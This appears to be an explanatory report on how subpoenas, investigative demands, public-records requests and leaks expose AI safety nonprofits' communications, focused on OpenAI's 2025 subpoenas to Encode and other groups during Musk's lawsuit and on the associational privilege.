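# Subpoenas, records requests and leaked emails: the legal exposure of AI safety groups

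## By what legal routes can outsiders obtain a group's private communications?

AI safety groups are the nonprofits, research institutes and university labs that study serious risks from artificial intelligence or campaign about them. Like most organizations, they do much of their work by email and chat, assuming that nobody outside will read it. In early August 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on the AI policy nonprofit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. In 2009, someone copied a large batch of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and posted them online, which started the Climategate affair.

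Outsiders can obtain a group's private communications by five main routes. Someone in a lawsuit can serve a third-party subpoena, a court-backed demand for documents or testimony from a person or group outside the case. A state attorney general or a government agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which is similar but comes before any lawsuit is filed. A congressional committee can issue its own subpoena. Almost anyone can file a public-records request for a public body's records under a freedom-of-information law. Finally, someone who has access to the communications, or who breaks in, can leak them.

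Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other and from outsiders. A motion to quash is a request for a court to cancel or narrow a subpoena, and a motion to compel is a request for a court to order someone to comply with one. A protective order is a court order that limits what a subpoena's recipient must disclose or who may see it.

| Route | Who can use it | Against whom | Judge's approval first? | Who goes to court after a refusal | Does the material become public? |
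|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party subpoena | Either side in a lawsuit | Anyone who may hold relevant evidence | No | For documents, usually the sender; for testimony, the recipient | Not automatically, but it can surface in court filings or at trial |
| Civil investigative demand | A state attorney general or an agency | Anyone who may hold information about a suspected violation | No | Usually the government; in some states the recipient | Often confidential at first; it can surface if the government sues |
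| Congressional subpoena | A House or Senate committee | Nearly any person or group in the United States | No | The committee or the Justice Department, usually after a contempt vote | If the committee chooses |
| Public-records request | Usually anyone | Public bodies only | No | The requester | In effect yes, since the requester can publish it |
| Leak | An insider or an intruder | Anyone | No | Nobody; the victim can only sue or call the police afterwards | Usually, and often all at once |

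### No judge at the start

Unlike a search warrant, an ordinary subpoena in a federal lawsuit doesn't need a judge's approval. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the issuing court's clerk must give a signed but otherwise blank subpoena form to any party who asks for one. A lawyer who may practice in the issuing court can also sign one without going to the clerk. A company's own counsel can therefore write the list of documents, sign the subpoena and send it out, and a judge sees the list only if somebody contests it. The NonProfit Times' *The Civil Investigative Demand* says that a subpoena requires a judge's sign-off and a civil investigative demand does not, which is right about the demand but wrong about these subpoenas.

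Statutes let attorneys general and agencies investigate before they sue. Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* recounts that state attorneys general told the Supreme Court their investigative demands are routine tools in consumer protection, antitrust, data privacy, environmental and charity investigations. Charity law is the obvious worry for a nonprofit, but consumer law can apply too, because a group that asks the public for money can be accused of misleading its donors.

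In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general, relying partly on a consumer fraud statute, gave First Choice Women's Resource Centers 30 days to hand over 28 categories of documents. First Choice is a religious nonprofit in the state that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The attorney general called his demand a subpoena, as officials often do, but it worked as a civil investigative demand. One category covered the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of everyone who had donated by any means other than one particular webpage. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) that his office had received no complaints about the group from the public.

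Government agencies have recently used the same kind of power on AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harms to consumers. CBS News reported that California's attorney general had also subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its models (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). These investigations targeted companies, but an outside group that had corresponded with one of them about an incident could hold relevant evidence.

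In Congress, only the majority can in practice compel testimony or documents. House Democrats could send OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of August 24, 2026, but they needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to get AI chief executives under oath, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. A majority can subpoena a nonprofit for its correspondence. In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed three left-wing nonprofits while tracing $39 million that the businessman Neville Roy Singham had given them. King (2026) reported in *House panel subpoenas three far-left nonprofits as part of probe* that the committee had first asked the groups for information, including their communications with Singham, and that its chairman said they had not produced a "single responsive document."

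Legislatures other than Congress can also issue subpoenas. New York's city council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to testify at a hearing on AI safety in October 2026, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear, according to *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI* (Stan, 2026).

### What a refusal sets in motion

The recipient of a document subpoena can object by letter to the lawyer who signed it, within 14 days or by the compliance date, whichever comes first. The usual grounds are privilege (a legal right to keep something confidential), relevance, and the burden and cost of searching. Once the recipient has objected, it need not produce anything unless a court orders it, as the law firm Potter Anderson explains in *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*. The party seeking the documents then has to decide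 whether they are worth asking the court for that order, through a motion to compel.

Rule 45 also gives subpoena recipients who are not part of a lawsuit some protection from its costs. Disputes over compliance start in the district where the recipient has to comply, so a nonprofit in Washington can normally contest a subpoena from a California case close to home. If the judge orders production, the order must protect such a recipient from significant expense.

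An objection letter does not work against a federal subpoena for a deposition, which is sworn questioning outside the courtroom. The witness has to file a motion to quash, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Filing an objection or a notice of intent*. A researcher who receives demands for both emails and a deposition can therefore withhold the emails by sending a letter, but has to file a motion to avoid the deposition. A recipient who neither objects nor complies risks contempt of court.

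Civil investigative demands (CIDs) mostly work like document subpoenas. Lawyers call them "non-self-executing", meaning that the recipient has to hand over material only if a court agrees to enforce the demand. The Arizona Legislature's *44-1406. Investigation; service of demand sanctions; confidentiality*, for example, lets the attorney general sue for an enforcement order if the recipient objects or fails to comply. But states differ, and a group that assumes it can simply refuse and wait may be wrong. *Recent decisions on CID enforcement*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes a 2023 Massachusetts ruling that telling the attorney general of a refusal does not oblige him or her to take the next legal step.

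Two days before the deadline, First Choice sued in federal court to block the demand, and the attorney general then sued in state court to enforce it. The state judge refused to quash the subpoena but did not order immediate production. According to Oyez's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin*, the judge told the two sides to negotiate, and the demand for donor identities was narrowed to people who had given through two particular websites. In much of this area of law, the first demand is very broad, and what the recipient finally hands over depends on bargaining as much as on any ruling.

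The lower federal courts dismissed the group's own lawsuit, reasoning that it had suffered no injury because no court had ordered it to produce anything. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices reasoned that a demand for donors' names discourages people from giving as soon as it arrives, so the group could go to federal court without waiting for a state judge to enforce the demand. They did not decide whether the demand was lawful. They also left in place older decisions that made recipients of some federal agency subpoenas wait for the government to seek enforcement, distinguishing those cases partly because the recipients had complained only of future harm.

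A congressional committee's subpoena takes longer to enforce. The committee normally has to persuade the full House or Senate to vote for contempt, and then depends on the Justice Department to prosecute or on a judge to order compliance. But courts rarely let anyone sue a committee to stop a subpoena in advance, so a group may have to risk contempt before any judge hears its objections.

Under public-records laws, a public body has a duty to answer a request from the day it arrives, and it can withhold only records covered by an exemption in the law. If it refuses, the requester has to appeal or sue. (In Britain, the requester complains to the Information Commissioner, a regulator, before going to a tribunal.) A request can therefore be weaker than a subpoena against a university determined to withhold its records. But it costs little, and the requester doesn't need a lawsuit or, usually,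 a reason. The institution also decides what to release, and its interests may differ from those of the researcher who wrote the emails.

### Who ends up reading the material

Documents from discovery go first to the lawyers on the other side, often under a protective order. In the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, such an order bars people who receive discovery material from disclosing it without permission or using it commercially, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. One dispute in the case was over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs, which the newspapers' experts wanted so they could measure how often users ask about the news. The users were not parties to the lawsuit, but the newspapers could seek their conversations because OpenAI held them.

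Evidence can also move from one case to another. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a private journal that came to light in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. In March 2026 the magistrate judge handling discovery in the copyright litigation granted a motion to compel production of the same journal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). OpenAI also had to give the copyright plaintiffs deposition transcripts from the Musk trial, as MLex reported in *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*. Both orders concerned OpenAI, which was a party to the copyright cases, but a nonprofit that gives its emails to a company in one lawsuit should probably expect requests for them in the next, and the wording of the protective order will matter a good deal.

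Disclosure can cause harm even when it is confidential, because people sometimes fear the official who demanded it. Several First Choice donors said they would have been less likely to give if they had known the attorney general might learn their names. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a promise to keep the list from the public did not solve this problem.

Congressional committees can publish much of what they collect, in a report or at a hearing, and people who obtain documents through a public-records request can post them. In both cases, somebody has normally reviewed the documents first and had a chance to argue about what to withhold. Nobody does this before a leak, so a leaker can release private jokes, medical details and legal advice along with everything else, or pick out only the worst lines.

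### Which bodies are open to which route

Any organization's communications can be leaked, and nearly any organization can receive a subpoena or investigative demand. Legal exposure differs mainly because of public-records laws, which apply to public bodies.

A private nonprofit, such as a think tank or an independent research institute, can receive a subpoena from a company, an attorney general or a legislative committee. Public records laws do not normally cover it, even if it works entirely on public policy. The same is true of the private foundations that fund much of this work. An American foundation must list its grants in a public tax return, so outsiders can often see who funded whom, but the emails about a grant stay private unless outsiders obtain them another way.

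A public university in the United States is generally subject to both subpoenas and records requests. Each state has its own records law, and a few states allow only their own residents to make requests. A private university is usually subject only to subpoenas and investigative demands, so professors doing the same AI safety research at Berkeley, which is public, and Stanford, which is private, can have quite different legal exposure. In Britain, by contrast, the freedom-of-information law covers nearly all universities, including Oxford and Cambridge.

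Government AI institutes are subject to national freedom of information laws. The US Freedom of Information Act applies to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the British act applies to the UK AI Security Institute, part of a government ministry. Messages that outsiders send to either institute become government records, whatever kind of organization the sender works for.

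### One email, three holders

Suppose a professor at a public university in California emails the policy director of a private nonprofit blunt comments on a draft state AI bill. The policy director forwards the email to a program officer at the foundation that funds the work, so three organizations now have a copy in their files.

If an AI safety group emails a professor at a public university in California, a journalist, an industry lobbyist or a rival academic can request the email from the university under the state's public records law. The university's lawyers will decide whether an exemption applies, perhaps after asking the professor, and will release the email if none does.

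A records request to the nonprofit would fail. But if an AI company is in a lawsuit and can argue that the nonprofit's lobbying is relevant, its lawyers can subpoena every message about the bill, including the professor's email. An attorney general investigating the nonprofit's fundraising could ask for its correspondence with the foundation and get the forwarded copy of that email.

Even if the foundation has never met the professor, a congressional committee that wants to know how the foundation's money influences state legislation can subpoena its communications with the groups it funds. The Ways and Means Committee examined a similar connection, between Singham and his grantees, but started with the grantees.

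The professor does not fully control any of these copies and has no say over two of them. The nonprofit might fight a subpoena for a year while the university releases the same message within weeks. The professor also might not hear about the subpoena, because Rule 45 provides for notice to the other parties in the lawsuit before a document subpoena goes out, and the professor is not a party. Unless the nonprofit warns the professor, he or she may first learn of the subpoena when a court filing quotes the message.

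## What did OpenAI demand from AI policy nonprofits, and what came of it?

OpenAI served its 2025 subpoenas as the defendant in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, to which none of the nonprofits was a party. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identified seven recipients: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was funding or directing its critics. But it also asked for complete lists of funders, anything the groups had written about OpenAI's corporate structure and, in Encode's case, everything about a California bill that would regulate the company.

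### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in 2018 and set up a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, but he dropped the case the day before a hearing and filed a broader one in federal court two months later. Among many other claims, he alleged that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust by using money given for a public purpose to build a business for private gain.

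By then OpenAI was considering turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company with ordinary investors and a stated public mission), in which the nonprofit would own shares. Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop this, but the judge refused in March 2025.

The next month OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a years-long campaign of harassment. It listed press attacks, posts to his more than 200 million followers, what it called baseless lawsuits, and a "sham bid" for the company. Musk and a group of investors had made that bid in February 2025, offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI alleged that their letter contained no evidence of financing, and that one of the investors, Ron Baron, had admitted on CNBC that the point was to obtain "discovery" and get a look inside OpenAI.

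About four months before the nonprofits began accusing OpenAI of seeking private files on a pretext, OpenAI had made the same accusation against Musk. In 2023, Musk's lawyer had demanded confidential OpenAI documents, citing Musk's concern as a former donor and director, while Musk was building xAI in secret.

The counterclaims were OpenAI's best legal ground for questioning outsiders. Both of their legal claims, unfair competition and interference with OpenAI's business relationships, rested on the bid. OpenAI described the rest of the campaign mainly to show that Musk would keep going unless the court stopped him. It did not allege that he had funded or coordinated any nonprofit. Its closest allegation was that in March 2023 he had backed a six-month moratorium on training AI systems more advanced than GPT-4 so that xAI could catch up. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works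 on risks from AI, had published the open letter calling for that moratorium.

On August 12, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had to face OpenAI's counterclaims, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025). Nine days later, OpenAI told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about financing his bid for OpenAI. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent, according to Fortune (2025). Musk's approach to Zuckerberg explains why OpenAI asked small AI policy groups about Meta.

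### The recipients and their links to Musk

In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi collected both sides' public statements, including the text of OpenAI's requests. He is openly hostile to the company but quotes its defense at length. He also quotes Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring. Page reviewed the recipients he knew of and found that most had no role in the lawsuit.

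| Recipient | When | Connection to Musk or to the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Early August 2025 | Filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case; received money from the Future of Life Institute |
| The Midas Project | August 19, 2025 | Filed no brief; campaigned against the restructuring |
| CANI | By September 2025 | Opposed the restructuring; OpenAI suspected a link to Musk |
| Future of Life Institute | By October 2025 | Musk is an adviser |
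| LASST | By October 2025 | Filed no brief; involved in an open letter against the restructuring |
| Ekō | By October 2025 | Filed no brief; ran a petition against the restructuring |
| San Francisco Foundation | By October 2025 | A critic of OpenAI's structure |

Encode had the clearest link to the case. It had filed an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider to inform the court. Page wrote that the brief addressed one legal question, whether blocking the restructuring would be in the public interest. He added that nonprofits routinely file such briefs and that subpoenaing them for it is highly unusual. He implied that OpenAI would not subpoena Delaware's attorney general, who had also filed one in the case.

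Encode also had an indirect financial link to Musk. An article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, noted that Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, says that Musk does not fund Encode and that nobody there has ever spoken to him. Both can be true, since an adviser to a grantmaker doesn't necessarily have any say in its grants. The link is thin, but it would justify asking whether any of that money came from Musk.

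The case for suspecting the others was weaker. Founders of the subpoenaed groups said they had taken no money from Musk or Zuckerberg, according to the MEXC article, and Page wrote that every recipient he knew of had publicly criticized Musk. The groups all opposed OpenAI's plans. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on how the company had changed. It had also worked with Encode on an open letter asking OpenAI to be more transparent about the restructuring.

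The San Francisco Foundation, a large community foundation, is an odd fit for a list of suspected Musk allies. Its objection to OpenAI is about nonprofit governance. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is too closely tied to the business to make independent decisions. Their boards largely overlap.

### What OpenAI asked for

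In October 2025, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published nine requests to Encode and invited people to judge for themselves what they were about. The requests are probably from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally, because they refer throughout to "You or ENCODE" and Calvin says the subpoena sent to Encode's corporate address was about its funders and Musk.

| Subject | What OpenAI asked for | Limited to Musk? |
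|---|---|---|
| Encode's founding | Anything about involvement by Musk, his companies or his associates | Yes |
| Encode's advocacy | Anything about involvement by or coordination with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Zuckerberg on OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, but limited to those four and their associates |
| Correspondence | Messages exchanged with the same people and organizations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, but limited in the same way |
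| Money from Musk | Anything about actual or possible gifts, grants, loans or investments | Yes |
| All funding | Documents showing every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| OpenAI's structure | Everything about its governance and any possible change to it | No |
| SB 53 | Everything about the bill or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| The open letter | Anything about Musk's involvement in it | Yes |
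| Bids for OpenAI | Everything about the February 2025 bid or any other | No |

The requests about Musk make sense in a lawsuit against him. They were also easy to answer if, as Calvin says, the documents did not exist. The request about gifts covered money Musk had given "directly or indirectly", so it would have included any donation he had routed through the Future of Life Institute.

That makes it harder to see why OpenAI needed the name of every other donor. Its lawyers did limit the funding request to "documents sufficient to show" the funding sources, which in practice means enough paper to establish the facts, not every email that mentions a grant. Complying would not have taken much work, but the request still covered everyone who had ever given Encode money.

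Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Page replied that the amicus brief included funding information. They may have been talking about different things, because a statement of who paid for a brief is much narrower than a list of everyone who supports the organization.

The request about OpenAI's structure did not mention Musk. OpenAI already had its own records on the subject, so it stood to learn from Calvin mostly what critics had said to each other and to other people. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, received a similar request. He said that complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organization, former OpenAI employee and member of the public with whom his group had discussed the restructuring.

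OpenAI's request about SB 53 caused the most anger. The bill, which California's legislature was debating when Calvin received his subpoena, set transparency rules for large AI companies and protected their whistleblowers. OpenAI asked for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on the company, "including" any about coordination with Musk. Because the word "including" made Musk's involvement only an example, the request would have covered an email from Calvin to a state senator about the definition of a whistleblower, even if the email had nothing to do with Musk.

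The lawyers could have limited their request about SB 53 as they did for the open letter, where they asked only about involvement by Musk or his companies. They had also already asked about any coordination with Musk in Encode's lobbying about OpenAI, which would have covered much of what they could legitimately want to know about the bill.

The other subpoenas varied in what they covered. Johnston's did not mention SB 53, as Kwon pointed out, but OpenAI asked him for all The Midas Project's funding sources and for documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. According to Page, OpenAI asked LASST about two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501, and asked every group he knew of about its funders and OpenAI's governance.

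### Calvin's and Johnston's accounts

Calvin said he and his wife were sitting down to dinner on a Tuesday evening when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door with the subpoena. OpenAI wanted his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He kept the details quiet for about two months to avoid distracting from SB 53, and told the story in October, after the governor signed the bill.

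Calvin said that if OpenAI had only written to Encode's office about the group's funders and contacts with Musk, one could perhaps argue that it was acting in good faith. The demand for his own messages about a bill still before the legislature convinced him that it was not. He believed OpenAI was using its fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to suggest that Musk was behind all of them. Encode had three full-time employees, and he called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

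Johnston learned of his subpoena on August 19, when his roommate texted him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. The Midas Project received an identical subpoena. Johnston said he would happily have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him.

He guessed that OpenAI might have wanted to identify its opponents, or to overwhelm a tiny organization with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to allow the restructuring. He had no direct evidence for either motive.

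### OpenAI's defense

Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He argued that Musk was suing OpenAI for his own financial benefit and that it was strange for an AI safety group to side with him. He said an outside group that involves itself in a lawsuit should expect questions about who funds it and whether a competitor is involved. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, likewise said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

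He also disputed the impression that OpenAI had sent the police to Calvin's house. He said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor and that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers. He had been told that the process server called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

Some of what OpenAI did is defensible. It had accused Musk of running a campaign against it through several channels, and the judge had allowed the accusation to proceed. If Musk had been secretly paying nonprofits to attack the restructuring, that would have been further evidence of the campaign and a further reason for an injunction. Even Page accepted that the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to relevant information from third parties, provided its requests were narrow and well-founded. Covert funders don't usually disclose their payments, so a company that suspects such funding has to ask before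 it has proof.

But Kwon's argument that a safety group would need a special reason to side with Musk is weak. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI alignment researcher, replied that most people in the AI safety community were skeptical of OpenAI's move toward a for-profit structure. They saw the nonprofit's control as a safeguard that OpenAI was weakening. On that view, Encode would have opposed the restructuring whoever was suing, so its brief is almost no evidence that Musk was behind it.

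The argument about joining a lawsuit also doesn't apply to groups that filed nothing. When Johnston raised this, Kwon answered that The Midas Project and others had run campaigns "backing [Musk's] opposition" to the restructuring. That answer comes close to treating anyone who agreed with Musk on the issue as a suspect. If OpenAI was mainly worried about payments from Musk, it could also have looked for them in the records of Musk and his companies, which already had to answer discovery requests as parties to the case.

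On SB 53, Kwon said that asking for "all" documents is standard, that lawyers on each side then negotiate the request down, and that critics were fixating on one word. He is right about the general practice, as the First Choice case showed. But the recipient has to pay a lawyer to negotiate, while the sender can add another broad request at almost no cost. Page called the result "an effective tax on criticism".

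Kwon also said that OpenAI had never opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards. Calvin disagreed. He said OpenAI had written to the governor asking him to exempt any company that does evaluation work with the federal government, which would have gutted the bill. On either account, OpenAI was lobbying on the bill while it demanded private messages about it from Calvin, who was lobbying on it too.

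Those messages could also have exposed people inside the company. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor, pointed out that some of the messages involved former OpenAI employees. A group working on a whistleblower law is likely to hear from such people in confidence, and they would be unlikely to want OpenAI to read what they had said.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the company. He wrote that he was speaking up at possible risk to his career, that "this doesn't seem great", and that he did not want OpenAI to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it could fight him over the many things he had done in public. In 2024, OpenAI had to abandon agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing it. Achiam said the lesson of that crisis was that the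 company could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy".

Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, said he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He called the tactics "scorched-earth", which the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought extremely hyperbolic. Lee also suggested a less sinister explanation than Calvin's: OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That seems plausible, and it would explain why the requests covered so much besides Musk. But Kwon defended the requests and did not say the lawyers had gone too far, so by October the company was endorsing them, even if no executive had read them in August.

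The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The requests themselves are public, and several were a fair attempt to find out whether Musk was involved. But the requests for everything about SB 53 and everything about OpenAI's structure were far too broad for that purpose, and the request for every donor is hard to justify when OpenAI had asked separately about money from Musk.

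### What OpenAI got

Encode sent a written objection explaining why it would not hand over its private communications. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon described events somewhat differently, saying that the two sides' lawyers had civil and professional exchanges, and that Calvin's lawyer said some of the material did not exist and refused to respond to other requests. Kwon agreed with Calvin on the result, writing that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered and that discovery had closed, "and that's that". Johnston said less about his response, only that the attempt "didn't work".

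After an objection, OpenAI's next step would have been a motion to compel. Neither Calvin nor Kwon mentioned one, or any ruling on whether the requests to Encode were lawful. If OpenAI did let the matter drop, that would be weak evidence of bad faith, because lawyers in large cases often send many subpoenas and pursue only the few that look worth a court fight. Critics can still argue that OpenAI never much wanted the documents and that its purpose was to deliver the subpoenas.

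In October, two months after OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, Kwon wrote that the company was "still" curious whether the group was working with a competitor, but he offered no proof that it was. If any other recipient had turned over documents showing payments from Musk, that would have been an obvious time to mention them, so his silence is evidence against the supposed conspiracy.

Calvin also said that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for its conduct in discovery more broadly, but he did not identify the ruling. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on August 29 that a magistrate judge had blocked OpenAI from further discovery into Musk's bid and any role Meta or Zuckerberg had played in it, finding that those subjects had to wait. That decision came around the same time, but it was not about the nonprofits and may not be the one Calvin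 meant. It still weakened OpenAI's position toward them, because the bid was the basis of both counterclaims and OpenAI had asked Calvin about the bid, Meta and Zuckerberg.

Both campaigns that OpenAI had asked about soon ended. SB 53 became law despite the subpoenas. In October OpenAI announced its restructuring, which gave Microsoft a 27% stake and, the company said, kept the nonprofit in control, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. There is no sign that the subpoenas affected the decision on the restructuring.

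Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026 on two remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Before the trial, Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the court to restore OpenAI's status as a nonprofit research organization and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. The case could also have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion (Ruwitch, 2026).

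On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired, and the judge accepted the verdict the same day. Because the verdict concerned only timing, it is not evidence of whether anyone had been coordinating with him.

*Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that in late May Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and getting ready for a possible second phase of the case, on his antitrust claims. The magistrate judge had only postponed discovery into the bid, so if the second phase goes ahead, OpenAI could ask to reopen the subject and the nonprofits could receive new subpoenas about it.

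## When can a group refuse a subpoena from a company in a lawsuit?

A nonprofit that receives a company's subpoena can usually refuse the parts that have little to do with the lawsuit or would cost too much to answer. In some courts it can also refuse to reveal how it plans its advocacy, because the First Amendment protects private political association. Amazon Watch, an environmental nonprofit, used that protection to defeat a subpoena from Chevron in 2013. But the protection mostly covers messages among people who set a group's strategy, and much of what OpenAI wanted from Encode had gone to people outside the organization.

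### Relevance, burden and cost

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. The same limits apply when a company uses Rule 45 to subpoena someone who isn't a party to the lawsuit. Judges assess relevance against the claims the two sides have made, so a document isn't relevant just because it is about the company or the company's lawyers want it.

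A judge decides whether a request is proportional by considering how much is at stake in the lawsuit, how much the documents would help resolve it, who can get them most easily and what each side can afford. The judge must also limit a request if it duplicates other evidence or if the company could get the documents from a more convenient source. This is often the best argument a group outside the lawsuit can make, because the parties usually have their own copies of the most important documents.

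If a group files a timely motion, a judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that allows too little time, demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden, according to the text of Rule 45 on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal law. A company also can't make a group produce documents more than 100 miles from where the group regularly does business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois's copy of the rule. Since most groups now send their documents electronically, the distance limit matters mainly because it determines which court hears the dispute.

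The judge in the recipient's local court can transfer the dispute to the court handling the lawsuit if the recipient agrees or the circumstances are exceptional. Otherwise the local judge decides it, and may know almost nothing about the lawsuit and so may find it hard to tell which documents matter.

The 14-day written objection is worth sending even if the group also plans to file a motion to quash. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press gives this advice for federal courts in the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi), because the objection leaves it to the company to seek a court order. A group that is willing to hand over some material can also ask for a protective order under Rule 26, an option Potter Anderson lists alongside objections and motions to quash. Such an order could, for instance, keep the documents away from the company's executives.

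Despite Rule 45's protection against significant expense, a group that fights a subpoena generally pays its own lawyers. The main exception is a sanction. A company and its lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense on the recipient, and if they don't, the judge must impose an appropriate penalty, which can include the recipient's legal fees. (Decisions from before December 2013 cite this duty as Rule 45(c). It is now Rule 45(d), after the renumbering set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Comparison of Prior Federal Civil Rule 45*.)

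### The associational privilege

Anyone who receives a subpoena can object that it seeks irrelevant material or is too burdensome. Advocacy groups can also claim associational privilege, the First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors or internal communications. The privilege dates to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The Court recognized that forcing a group to name its members can discourage people from joining, even if the state doesn't intend that.

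The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the West, applied this to civil discovery in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). California voters had passed Proposition 8, which limited marriage to opposite-sex couples. Couples suing to overturn it demanded the internal communications of the campaign behind it, hoping to find evidence about what voters had intended. The trial judge thought the privilege protected, at most, the names of ordinary volunteers, but the appeals court held that it could also cover what a campaign's leaders wrote to each other.

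The group claiming the privilege must first make a prima facie showing, which means presenting enough evidence to establish its point unless the other side rebuts it. It can show that disclosure would lead to harassment, cause members to leave or discourage new ones from joining, or that it would have other consequences that objectively suggest a chilling effect on the group.

This standard is not hard to meet. One member of the campaign's executive committee declared that disclosure would "drastically alter how I communicate in the future" and that he would think hard before sponsoring a ballot measure again. The judges acknowledged that the campaign's evidence gave few details, but they thought it almost self-evident that people would talk less freely if their opponents could read the conversation. They added that a protective order would reduce that harm but not eliminate it.

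The party that wants the documents then has to show a heightened need for them. The information must be highly relevant, a stricter standard than Rule 26 sets, and unavailable elsewhere. The request must also be carefully tailored to avoid unnecessary interference with protected activity. The judge weighs the need for the documents against the harm to the group, considering how important the lawsuit is and how central the information is to it.

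The couples met the ordinary standard of relevance but not the higher one. The campaign had already agreed to hand over everything it had sent to voters, and an expert witness could testify about whether its advertising appealed to hostility toward gay people. The judges did not rule out that a narrower request for some of the internal messages could succeed.

The privilege can apply to OpenAI's subpoenas even though OpenAI is a company and the First Amendment restrains only the government, because a court order to produce documents is an act of government whoever asked for it. The Tenth Circuit said in *Grandbouche v. Clancy* (1987) that the privilege applies even if everyone in the lawsuit is private, and the Ninth Circuit has quoted it on this point. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project received his subpoena in Oklahoma, which is in the Tenth Circuit, so a judge there would probably have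 started from *Grandbouche*. Under that decision, courts also consider how central the information is to the case and whether the company could get it less intrusively.

### What the privilege leaves out

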